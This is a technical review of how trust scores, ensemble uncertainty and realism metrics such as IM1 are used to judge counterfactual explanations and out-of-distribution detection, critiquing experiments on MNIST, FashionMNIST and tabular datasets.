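The trust score does use labels. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed it to judge whether a classifier's prediction is reasonable, in two steps:

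1. Within each class, discard a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, choosing those in the sparsest surroundings. This density filter removes outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the input to what remains of each class, and compute

$$\text{trust}(x)=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}.$$

A score above 1 means the input is closer to its predicted class than to any other, and a score below 1 means some other class is closer.

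Delaney and colleagues switched the filter off by setting $\alpha$ to 0. They measured the distance to a class as the straight-line distance, across all 784 pixel values, to the tenth-nearest training image in that class. Using the tenth-nearest image partly replaces the filter, since a single stray or mislabelled image can't make a whole class seem close.

### Clothing shown to a digit classifier

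The network classified 98.93% of the MNIST test images correctly. Delaney and colleagues then gave it images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images of the same size. None of the network's ten digit labels is right for these images, so a good check should flag them all.

The network labelled one pair of trousers as a 7 with a softmax probability of 99.21%, and the trust score was 0.907. It often labelled shirts as an 8 with a probability of about 99%. The clothing images had a mean trust score of 0.971, significantly lower than that of the digits. Digit prototypes, which are highly typical examples of each class, averaged 1.56. Images that LOF marked as OOD also had lower trust scores (0.971 on average) than those it accepted (1.319). The clothing and the flagged images may have the same mean because LOF flagged nearly all the clothing and few of the digits, but the paper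 doesn't report these counts.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that softmax probability is a poor indicator of distribution shift and that trust scores are more reliable. Their examples show that softmax can fail badly, but they don't report how often each score separates a digit from a piece of clothing, so the experiment doesn't establish which score is better.

Softmax looks much better in an earlier experiment with the same two datasets. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, an ordinarily trained network had a mean confidence of 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on clothing. Given one random image of each kind, the digit had the higher confidence 97.2% of the time. A threshold that accepted 95% of digits also accepted 12.1% of the clothing. Delaney and colleagues used a different network, so the trousers may have been less exceptional for it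 than these figures suggest, but clothing is evidently an easy test.

Softmax did worse on harder images in the same experiment. With handwritten letters in place of clothing, the digit had the higher confidence 88.3% of the time. With noise adjusted to raise the network's confidence, the figure fell to 3.1%, and the mean confidence on the adjusted noise was 1.000. This last test most resembles a counterfactual search, which also adjusts an image to raise a probability. Clothing images were not optimised in this way, so a score that detects them may still miss counterfactuals.

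Delaney and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.78 between the trust score and the dropout mean, and took it as evidence that the trust score is a useful proxy for uncertainty. The paper doesn't specify which images they used. If they pooled digits and clothing, any two scores that are higher for digits would be correlated, even if they were unrelated within each group. Such a correlation would be little help in judging one digit-like counterfactual against another.

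### Three counterfactuals for each misread digit

The second experiment used the 107 test digits that the network misclassified. For a 5 that the network classified as a 3, the explanation has the form "if the image had looked like this, the system would have called it a 5". Three methods supplied the altered images.

W-CF is a version of the Wachter search that measures distance as the sum of absolute pixel changes. Delaney and colleagues set it to reach a probability of 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.01, for any class other than the predicted one.

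Proto-CF adds terms meant to keep the result realistic. Its loss is

$$c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta L_1+L_2+L_{\text{AE}}+L_{\text{proto}}.$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ rewards a change of class, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalise the size of the change, which favours small edits to few pixels. $L_{\text{AE}}$ uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It tends to distort images unlike its training data, so the search penalises the rebuilding error. $L_{\text{proto}}$ is the distance to a prototype of the target class, and minimising it moves the image towards typical members of that class.

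NUN-CF returns an existing training image rather than generating a new one. It picks the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the image from another class closest to the original in straight-line pixel distance.

| Method | Trust score | Dropout mean | Dropout spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUN-CF | 1.180 | 0.931 | 0.115 |
| W-CF | 1.017 | 0.761 | 0.294 |
| Proto-CF | 0.977 | 0.667 | 0.242 |

NUN-CF scores best on all three measures. Proto-CF scores worst on the dropout mean and the trust score, while W-CF scores worst on the spread.

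NUN-CF leads largely because it returns real training images by design, and the trust score rewards closeness to training images. If the score used only the nearest image, the distance to the predicted class would be zero and the score infinite whenever the network agreed with the image's label. Using the tenth-nearest image reduces this advantage, but the returned image still counts as one of the ten. The dropout figures also favour NUN-CF, because the network was trained on these images and is likely to be confident about them.

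Even so, its average of 1.180 is well below the 1.319 for images that LOF accepted in the first experiment. A misread digit is often ambiguous, and the closest training image from another class is likely to be ambiguous too. NUN-CF also changes far more pixels than a search for small edits would. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and add that the method is often impractical when images are poorly aligned or the training set lacks variety.

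The W-CF results are harder to interpret. The search aims for a probability of 0.5, so a dropout mean of 0.761 is surprisingly high, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The trust scores were almost identical to those of the original misread images. W-CF often alters an image imperceptibly, so its distance to each class stays almost the same. But if the old and new labels are the two nearest classes, changing the label swaps the two distances in the ratio, so a score of 1.25 would become 0.8. The nearly unchanged scores therefore suggest that most of these digits were already about equally far from both classes. If so, W-CF's score of 1.017 mainly reflects ambiguous handwriting and doesn't show whether the pixel changes took the image outside the data.

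Proto-CF's result is the most puzzling. Two of the method's terms are meant to make the image resemble real data, yet its average trust score of 0.977 is almost the same as the clothing's 0.971. Delaney and colleagues interpret the low score as a sign that its counterfactuals poorly resemble training images of the target class, and they describe many of the images as blurry and ambiguous, which supports that interpretation. But the trust score doesn't reflect how much more a blurry digit resembles a digit than a pair of trousers does.

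### Near the boundary or far from everything

For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, with all the training examples of one class at 0 and all those of the other at 10. The classifier assigns each input to the nearer class.

| Input | Distance to other class | Distance to predicted class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 990 | 1.01 |

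The input at 5 is midway between the classes, and the one at 1000 is far from both, but their scores are nearly equal. The same happens in any number of dimensions, because the distances from an input to two training examples can differ by at most the distance between those examples. As the input moves away from all the data, their ratio therefore approaches 1. A score near 1 can indicate either class overlap, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or a lack of nearby data, which is epistemic.

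A high score isn't reliable either. The input at 20 is well outside the data, as far from its own class as the two classes are from each other, yet it scores 2. An input at 6.7, between the classes, scores about the same.

The trust score gives mixed results on the loan example. We again use one past applicant at each whole number from 1 to 10, and measure the distance to the single nearest applicant in each class. The counterfactual (5, 3) is 1.41 from a refused applicant and 2 from an approved one, so its trust score is 0.71, a clear and correct warning. But (50, 3) is 46.0 from the nearest refused applicant and 40.6 from the nearest approved one, so it scores 1.13, higher than (5, 3) even though it is much farther from both classes.

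Both LOF and a plain distance to the nearest training examples would separate 5 from 1000. Delaney and colleagues had LOF available from their first experiment but didn't report it for the counterfactuals. It might have shown whether Proto-CF's images were outside the data or merely between two digits.

### What the theorem covers

Delaney and colleagues also support the trust score by citing a proof by Jiang and colleagues that, with enough data, a high score implies agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier and a low score implies disagreement. The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable class given the true distribution, so no classifier makes fewer errors, but it can still be wrong where classes overlap. Jiang and colleagues note that the score predicts when a classifier is making an unreasonable decision, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it predicts misclassification.

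The proof assumes that closeness indicates class membership. If an input's distance to the dense part of one class is less than $1-\gamma$ times its distance to that of another, the first class must be the more probable one at that input. Leaving aside an error term that shrinks as data accumulate, the conclusions are

$$\text{trust}(x)<1-\gamma\;\Rightarrow\;\text{disagreement},\qquad \text{trust}(x)>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agreement}.$$

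The theorem implies nothing about scores between these values. With $\gamma=0.1$, this range is 0.90 to 1.11. The averages for clothing, Proto-CF and W-CF fall inside it, as does the trousers' score of 0.907. Only NUN-CF's average falls outside.

The theorem also requires the density filter, with $\alpha$ larger than the share of noise in the data, but Delaney and colleagues turned the filter off. This may matter little in practice. Jiang and colleagues also skipped the filter on MNIST to save time, and choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation didn't improve their results on image data.

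A larger problem for OOD detection is that agreement with the best possible digit classifier is meaningless for an image of trousers. There is also no evidence about class probabilities in regions without data, and so no support for assuming that the nearer class is more probable there. Jiang and colleagues mention monitoring for distribution shift as a possible use, but their main experiments test whether the score can distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary test data.

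### How trust scores have fared since

In those experiments, the trust score beat the classifier's own confidence on five small benchmark datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage narrowed as a network became more accurate. The trust score offered little or no improvement on MNIST and two sets of colour images, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on a fourth image dataset, CIFAR-100, essentially negative. For these image datasets, they computed distances using the outputs of the network's internal layers, often compressed to 20 dimensions, whereas Delaney and colleagues used all 784 raw pixel values.

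Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, compared the trust score with softmax probability and Monte Carlo dropout as ways to find a network's errors. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve for detecting these errors, in per cent, and higher is better.

| Dataset and network | Softmax | Dropout | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
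| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 38.2 | 52.2 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.1 | 38.5 | 35.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN), small convolutional | 48.2 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 45.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-100, large convolutional | 72.0 | 72.6 | 66.8 |

The trust score did much better than the others with the simplest network. With a convolutional network on MNIST, the setting closest to that of Delaney and colleagues, it was barely ahead of softmax and behind dropout. On the three colour datasets, it came last. Corbière and colleagues suggest that local distances become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces. (The comparison covers errors on ordinary test images, so it doesn't settle how the three rank on OOD inputs.)

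*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class with the classifier's full set of output probabilities. Keeping the individual similarities avoids one weakness of the trust score, which divides one distance by another and so loses their sizes.

The plain ratio is still in use for counterfactuals. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* computes it from the average distance to the three nearest training examples in each class, so the ratio still approaches 1 far from the data. The study also reports the average distance to the five nearest training examples of any class. If each class in the example with classes at 0 and 10 has at least five training examples, that distance is 5 for the input at 5 and 990 for the input at 1000.

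## Steering the search by the model's uncertainty

Delaney and colleagues scored counterfactuals only after a search had produced them. A low score can justify discarding a counterfactual, but it doesn't provide a better one. Other researchers have used the model's uncertainty to steer the search itself toward inputs on which the model is confident. This brings the search closer to the data only if the model becomes less confident away from the data.

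### Finding an input the model is sure about

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLUE, a method for explaining a classifier's uncertainty rather than its decisions. CLUE takes an input on which the classifier is uncertain and looks for a similar one on which it is certain. The differences between the two show which features caused the uncertainty. The predicted class may or may not change.

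The simplest approach is to change the input in whichever direction lowers the uncertainty fastest. When Antorán and colleagues tried this on the pixels of a digit, one step produced an image that looked like noise but had low predictive entropy. This happened even though their classifier was a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights and should therefore represent epistemic uncertainty well.

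CLUE avoids this by searching the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an input resembling the training data. Write $z$ for the list of numbers (the latent code), $g$ for the decoder, $H$ for the classifier's uncertainty and $d$ for a weighted distance from the original input $x$. CLUE looks for

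$$\arg\min_z\; H\bigl(y\mid g(z)\bigr)+d\bigl(g(z),x\bigr).$$

The search starts from the code of the original input. At each step it decodes the current code, measures the uncertainty and the distance, and adjusts the code to lower their sum. It runs for at most 35 steps.

To test whether the results were realistic, Antorán and colleagues used artificial data from a known source. The source was a separate generative model trained on a real dataset, and they trained the classifier and CLUE's VAE on samples from it. They could then calculate how likely each counterfactual was under the source and how uncertain its true label was. A counterfactual that merely exploits a weakness in the classifier does badly on this test, because the source doesn't share the weakness.

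A score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) combined the reduction in true uncertainty with the counterfactual's likelihood. For aleatoric uncertainty on MNIST, CLUE scored 0.15 and the single step through pixel space scored 0.70. A third method, which replaces selected parts of the input with values from a generative model, scored 0.52, but it did better than CLUE on law school data with only four features.

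In a user study, machine learning students saw one example on which a model was uncertain and one on which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain on a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE generated the certain example, 62% when other people picked it or it was chosen at random, and 53% when it came from the single gradient step. Each condition had only ten participants.

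CLUE's results also depend on the VAE. A VAE with too little capacity smooths out unusual features when it rebuilds an image, which lowers the classifier's uncertainty before the search begins. CLUE then highlights features that the VAE can't reproduce, whether or not they made the classifier uncertain.

*δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) limits how far the search can go, because without a limit it can move far from the original and return a confident image of any class. The method keeps the code within a distance δ of the original's code and moves it back to the edge of that region whenever it leaves. It also starts the search from many points, since an ambiguous 7 might be close to both a clear 7 and a clear 9.

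They tried values of δ from 0.5 to 3.5 on the eight MNIST test digits with the most uncertain predictions. A larger δ gave lower uncertainty but moved the results further from the original. When δ was small and the objective had no distance term, the limit stopped almost every search at the edge of the permitted region. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) notes that many starting points lead to redundant solutions, and proposes optimising the variety of the set directly.

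### Realism, ambiguity and Proposition 1

Schut and colleagues use the classifier's own uncertainty, rather than a generative model, to search for realistic counterfactuals. They wanted to avoid generative models because these take work to build and maintain, suit some datasets poorly and, in the case of VAEs, tend to produce blurry images.

They argue that an interpretable counterfactual has to be realistic and unambiguous. If the goal is to turn a 9 into a 4, an image that resembles no normal 4 is unrealistic, and one that could be read as either digit is ambiguous. They take low epistemic uncertainty as a sign that an input is realistic, because it should mean that the input is close to the training data. They take low aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that it is unambiguous, because it should mean that the classes don't overlap there.

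Their objective starts from the Wachter search and replaces the distance with a measure of interpretability, $h$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\ell(f,x',y')+h(x').$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y'\mid x')$, which falls as the probability of the target class rises, and $h$ is the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction. In the entropy decomposition, $h$ is the total uncertainty, the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, so a low value means that both are low.

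Proposition 1 states that any input that minimises the cross-entropy also minimises $h$. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum of 0 when the target class has probability 1. All other classes then have probability 0, so the entropy is 0 as well. Schut and colleagues therefore drop $h$, and with it the need to tune $\lambda$, leaving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell(f,x',y').$$

A softmax output never reaches 1, but the result still holds approximately. With ten classes and an averaged probability of 0.99 for the target, the entropy is at most 0.11 bits out of a possible 3.32. Disagreement between the members is part of that entropy, so it can't exceed 0.11 bits either.

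A targeted adversarial attack also minimises the simplified objective. Nothing in this objective favours realistic inputs, so any realism has to come from the classifier.

### Changing one feature at a time

The objective no longer contains a distance, so Schut and colleagues rely on the search procedure to keep changes small. Starting from the original input, they repeat four steps:

1. Calculate how the loss, averaged over the ensemble's members, responds to a small change in each feature.
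2. Pick the feature with the greatest effect, leaving out any that has already reached its maximum number of changes.
3. Move that feature by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping it within its permitted range.
4. Stop if the averaged probability of the target class has reached a chosen level, or if the steps have run out.

On MNIST, each step changed one pixel by a fifth of the range from black to white, and each pixel could change up to five times. The limit of 3,920 steps was just enough to move all 784 pixels across the full range. The required probability was 0.99. A user can also lock features that a person can't change, such as the location of a house.

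The procedure adapts the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), an adversarial attack that also changes the most influential features one by one. Schut and colleagues changed how it ranks features, applied it to an ensemble, and added adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. They made these images with a fast one-step attack strong enough to fool an ordinary classifier 90% of the time. They expected the training to improve the uncertainty estimates and to stop the classifier from relying on patterns that look like noise to people.

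The result of the search depends heavily on the ensemble, as the loan example shows. Suppose the search starts from the refused applicant at (3, 3), moves in steps of 0.2 and has no cap on changes. If both members of the ensemble use only income, the search raises income alone and stops at the implausible point (9.6, 3), where both give a probability of 0.99.

If we replace one member with the model that uses only savings, the search alternates between the two features and stops at (9.6, 9.6), on the line where the real applicants lie. It alternates because raising income makes the first member more confident, after which savings has the greater effect on the averaged loss. At (9.6, 3), this ensemble's averaged probability is 0.55 and the disagreement is 0.69 bits. Both ensembles predict equally well for past applicants, but the same search finds a plausible counterfactual with this ensemble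 and an implausible one with the other.

### Scoring realism with autoencoders

Schut and colleagues measured realism with IM1, one of two scores proposed by Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, the paper that introduced Proto-CF. Both scores use autoencoders trained on different parts of the data. Let $A_{\text{target}}$ be an autoencoder trained only on the target class, $A_{\text{orig}}$ one trained only on the original class, and $A$ one trained on all classes. Then

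$$\text{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-A_{\text{target}}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-A_{\text{orig}}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \text{IM2}=\frac{\lVert A_{\text{target}}(x')-A(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. An IM1 below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual more accurately than the original-class one. A low IM2 means that the target-class autoencoder and the general one rebuild it in nearly the same way.

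Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate the IM1 and IM2 scores with two counterfactuals for images of a 5. One was meant to be a 3 but still looked like a 5, and it scored 1.81 on IM1 and 0.15 on IM2. The other was a recognisable 6 and scored 1.04 and 0.12.

Schut and colleagues compared their method with Proto-CF and the original JSMA attack on three datasets. They used 50 networks for MNIST and 20 for the two tabular datasets. They measured the size of each change as the sum of the absolute changes to the features (the L1 distance).

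| Dataset | Method | IM1 | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| MNIST | Proto-CF | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| Breast cancer | Schut and colleagues | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| Breast cancer | Proto-CF | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| Breast cancer | JSMA | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Boston housing | Schut and colleagues | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| Boston housing | Proto-CF | 2.55 | 0.73 |
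| Boston housing | JSMA | 1.50 | 0.72 |

Their method has the best IM1 on all three datasets. On MNIST it also makes smaller changes than Proto-CF, though on the tabular data its changes are about twice as large. In further tests on MNIST, IM1 improved as the ensemble grew to about ten networks and then levelled off. Adversarial training improved IM1 but led to larger changes.

The comparison with Proto-CF is less reliable than it appears in the table. Van Looveren and Klaise had reported an IM1 of 0.94 on the breast cancer data for the same version of their method, not 2.81. Schut and colleagues used the released code, matched the settings and repeated the experiment with a test set of the original size, but could not reproduce the 0.94. They acknowledge that this figure doesn't differ significantly from their own result. They also gave Proto-CF a specific target class, which is harder than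 its usual task of reaching any other class.

Scaling may have affected the tabular results too. The inputs ranged from 0 to 1 for the new method, while for Proto-CF they had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers converted the counterfactuals to a common scale before scoring them. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) shows that differences in scaling can make IM1 scores incomparable.

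JSMA's scores raise doubts about IM1. The attack scored better than Proto-CF on every dataset, even though Schut and colleagues stress that it does not generate realistic explanations. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that tiny, adversarial-like changes can get good IM1 scores. On a more complex image dataset, IM1 and IM2 barely distinguished three very different counterfactual methods.

IM1 shares a weakness with the trust score because both are ratios. IM1 is about 1 whether both autoencoders rebuild an image badly, with errors of 50 and 50, or well, with errors of 0.5 and 0.5.

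Schut and colleagues tested IM1 and IM2 on real MNIST digits of the target class, which are as good as a counterfactual can be, and on random images from EMNIST, a related collection that includes handwritten letters. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups but IM2 did not, so they left IM2 out. IM2 compares two autoencoders' reconstructions with each other, not with the image, so an image that neither autoencoder can rebuild may still score well if both fail in the same way.

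However, *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows two cases in which IM1 gave the better score to the less realistic counterfactual, while IM2 ranked the pair correctly. A gap of 0.98 to 1.12 is therefore modest evidence of greater realism.

### Whether confident inputs lie near data

Proposition 1 shows only that the classifier's output has low entropy when its prediction is near-certain. This is true of any classifier, including one that is near-certain everywhere. To conclude that an input is realistic, we must also assume that the ensemble's members disagree wherever data are missing. Schut and colleagues cite earlier experiments with deep ensembles and run their own check to support this assumption.

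That check compared predictive entropy on real breast cancer records with entropy on random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A single network didn't separate the two, but an ensemble of 50 networks with adversarial training separated them clearly. This is encouraging, but a random point is an easier case than a counterfactual, because the search looks for inputs on which the whole ensemble is confident. A few such inputs far from the data would be enough to mislead it. The check also used total entropy, which can rise because each member is unsure, even if they all agree.

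Their own images provide some evidence against the assumption. Because the search changes single pixels, its digits have more ragged strokes than real ones, but the search still accepts them because the model confidently assigns them to the target class. Schut and colleagues consider the raggedness a stylistic flaw that matters little for an explanation, since the images still show the main change, such as the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9. That may be right for a human reader, but they define realism as being likely under the distribution of the target class, and real digits don't have such ragged strokes.

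The noisy digit that Antorán and colleagues found is a clearer counterexample, although their network had no adversarial training. (Direct tests of whether uncertainty rises away from the data give mixed results.)

### Separate terms for each kind of uncertainty

Sokol and colleagues agree that epistemic uncertainty should indicate plausibility, but they doubt that raising the target probability is enough to control it. Their method has a separate term for each kind of uncertainty.

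They measure uncertainty around the counterfactual as well as at it. A point on the edge of a well-supported region can have the same epistemic uncertainty as one in the middle, but its surroundings will be more uncertain. They prefer the one in the middle, partly because people rarely follow advice exactly. Someone told to raise their income to £45,000 may end up with £43,000, and the prediction should still hold.

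At each step, the search samples points from a small ball around the current candidate and adds up their epistemic uncertainty, $EU_B$, and their aleatoric uncertainty, $AU_B$. With a fixed number of points, using the sum is equivalent to using the average, apart from a constant factor. While the target probability is below 0.5, the search raises it and lowers $EU_B$. Crossing the decision boundary usually means passing through a region of class overlap, so the search penalises aleatoric uncertainty only from 0.5 upwards. It then maximises

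$$\log p(y'\mid x')-\lambda_1 e^{EU_B}-\lambda_2 e^{AU_B}-\lambda_2\bigl(\lVert x-x'\rVert_1+\lVert x-x'\rVert_2\bigr).$$

The logarithm changes very steeply when the probability is small, and the exponentials keep it from dominating the uncertainty terms. A second version uses only uncertainty. It replaces the distances with a reward for having at least one point of high aleatoric uncertainty in the ball, which is meant to keep the counterfactual close to the decision boundary.

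Unlike FACE, this approach can propose counterfactuals that aren't training examples. Sokol and colleagues see that as an advantage, because the approach can suggest unusual but possible cases and doesn't reveal anyone's record.

They tested it on nine tabular datasets, using ensembles of 20 networks. Most of the results come from ensembles trained with DARE, which regularises the networks' weights to make their uncertainty estimates more reliable. They measured plausibility as the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest data point. One unit means the features differ by two median absolute deviations on average.

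They first compared searches that each used a single criterion. Over all datasets combined, the searches with an explicit epistemic term produced counterfactuals closer to the data than the others did, including the search that only raised the target probability.

The results for individual datasets are less consistent. Compared with raising the probability alone, limiting epistemic uncertainty at the counterfactual itself brought it closer to the data on only three of the nine datasets. On two of these three, the average target probability also fell sharply, from 0.97 to 0.64 on the diabetes data and from almost 1 to 0.56 on the Titanic passenger data. Averaging over the surroundings improved plausibility on six datasets, mostly by small amounts.

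### What adding distance changed

The next comparison was between the full version and the one that uses uncertainty alone.

| Dataset | Distance to data: uncertainty only | Distance to data: distance added | Target probability: uncertainty only | Target probability: distance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 104.7 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Breast cancer | 780.4 | 753.6 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Customer churn | 16.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
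| Recidivism | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Diabetes | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| FICO credit | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Home | 190.0 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Housing | 29.4 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Titanic | 55.7 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

When uncertainty alone guided the search, the counterfactuals were far from the data. Even on the diabetes data, where the gap was among the smallest, their features differed from the nearest real patient's by an average of nine median absolute deviations. Sokol and colleagues respond that the plausibility measure is a distance, so a method that ignores distance is bound to do badly on it. This is a fair objection when the differences are small, but it is hard to see how the data could support a prediction so far from any real patient.

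Adding the distance term brought the counterfactuals much closer to the data on eight of the nine datasets, but the target probability fell on the same eight. On the breast cancer data, the probability didn't fall and the counterfactuals stayed hundreds of units from the data. This suggests that the distance term works largely by stopping the search early. The original input is a real record, so a counterfactual that has barely moved from it is usually close to the data too.

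Confident counterfactuals near the data did exist for the breast cancer records. DiCE, a method designed to return a varied set of counterfactuals without using uncertainty, reached an average probability of 0.95 there at a distance of only 0.8. The version with distance did come closer to the data than DiCE on seven of the nine datasets, so it compares well with existing methods overall. (CLUE, another of the baselines, returned counterfactuals only on the recidivism data. It minimises uncertainty rather than aiming for a chosen class.)

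Sokol and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other kinds of ensemble. The first was a standard deep ensemble, whose networks train on the same data in different random orders. The networks were so alike that epistemic uncertainty was mostly close to 0, and the epistemic terms had almost no effect. On the recidivism data, the distance to the nearest data point was 5.5 with or without them.

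The second ensemble used adversarial training, following Schut and colleagues. It too had low epistemic uncertainty, and on the diabetes data the distance was 4.0 with or without the explicit terms. Sokol and colleagues also suspect that this ensemble gave the target class a probability above 0.5 in regions with few data, whereas the argument from Proposition 1 requires the probability there to be at most 0.5. They call for more research into the cause. On these datasets, neither standard nor adversarial training seems to have produced the disagreement that the argument requires.

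Greater disagreement didn't reliably help either. When the search only raised the target probability, counterfactuals for the standard ensemble were closer to the data than those for DARE on eight of the nine datasets. But the standard ensemble's counterfactuals also had lower target probabilities on all nine, so the difference may again reflect where the search stopped.

### Uncertainty depends on the models considered

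Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement among the models that remain possible after training, so it depends on which models were possible before training. Sokol and colleagues point out that a more restrictive class of models generally gives lower uncertainty. For example, linear models give confident predictions far from the data because the assumption of a straight boundary determines the prediction there.

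In the loan example, suppose the bank considers only models based on income. The data then leave a single candidate, $\sigma(\text{income}-5)$, and the epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including at (50, 3). Now suppose it also allows any weighted average of income and savings:

$$\sigma\bigl(w\cdot\text{income}+(1-w)\cdot\text{savings}-5\bigr),\qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

All values of $w$ fit the past records equally well, but at (50, 3) the probability of approval ranges from 0.12 at $w=0$ to almost 1 at $w=1$. The uncertainty at that point has gone from none to a great deal, although the data haven't changed.

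A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and bases its prediction in each box on the training examples inside it. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so a point far from the data gets the same prediction and uncertainty as the examples at the edge of the data. Sokol and colleagues note that closing the boxes on all sides could drastically change both. For linear models, they discuss adding a background class that represents the absence of data.

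Neural networks can fit almost any pattern, so in principle their uncertainty should be high where there are no data. The standard ensembles showed very little uncertainty there, because training repeatedly produced similar networks even though many different ones would have fitted the data. An ensemble's uncertainty therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the model class.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a model whose assumptions suit the application, rather than use a more complicated explanation method to compensate for a poorly chosen one. They favour inherently interpretable models, whose assumptions people can inspect. Their experiments used neural networks, though, and they accept that reliable uncertainty estimates are hard, and sometimes impossible, to obtain.

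## What detectors measure when tested on their own

A counterfactual search guided by uncertainty requires uncertainty to increase with distance from the training data. Researchers can test whether it does without generating counterfactuals. They train a model on one dataset, give it inputs from another, and check whether a detector scores inputs from the two datasets differently.

Tests of a detector on its own usually report two numbers. The AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

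In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most detectors are bound to fail some of these tests because they rely on a classifier trained only on its own classes. Training rewards it only for learning what separates those classes. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat because the aeroplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. A detector built on such a classifier can measure how hard an input is to label, or how far its features are from those of the training data, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

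### Uncertainty about the label

Confidence-based detectors use the classifier's output, such as its highest softmax probability or the entropy of its softmax distribution. These scores reflect uncertainty about which known label fits the input, which is different from uncertainty about whether any known label fits.

An in-distribution image can be hard to label. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several of its thousand classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photos and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the thousand classes. Confidence-based detectors separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

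A classifier can also be confident about an OOD image. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs, it confidently labelled the dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for dogs and trucks had almost the same distribution, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. Large ImageNet classifiers had the same problem with photos of striped textures, on which confidence-based detectors did about as well as guessing.

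Across 14 classifiers and three OOD datasets, the highest softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three other confidence-based scores also averaged over 60%. The language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did worse still. Its FPR@95 was at least 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% on pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. (The caption pairs pose the same task as the training data, so accepting them may do little harm.)

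### Distance between features

Feature-based detectors use the numbers that the network computes internally, often those just before its output. Write $h(x)$ for these features, $\mu_c$ for their average in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for their covariance within classes. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

$$\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c),$$

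which gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the training features vary little.

Feature-based detection fails if the OOD inputs have the same features as the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

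Even if some features do differ, the rest can hide the difference. Suppose a network has 100 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ in only one of them, by 5. The squared distance then averages 100 for in-distribution inputs and 125 for OOD ones, with standard deviations of about 14 and 17. This gives an AUROC of about 0.87. With 1,000 features, the AUROC falls to about 0.65, although the one informative feature alone would separate the groups almost perfectly.

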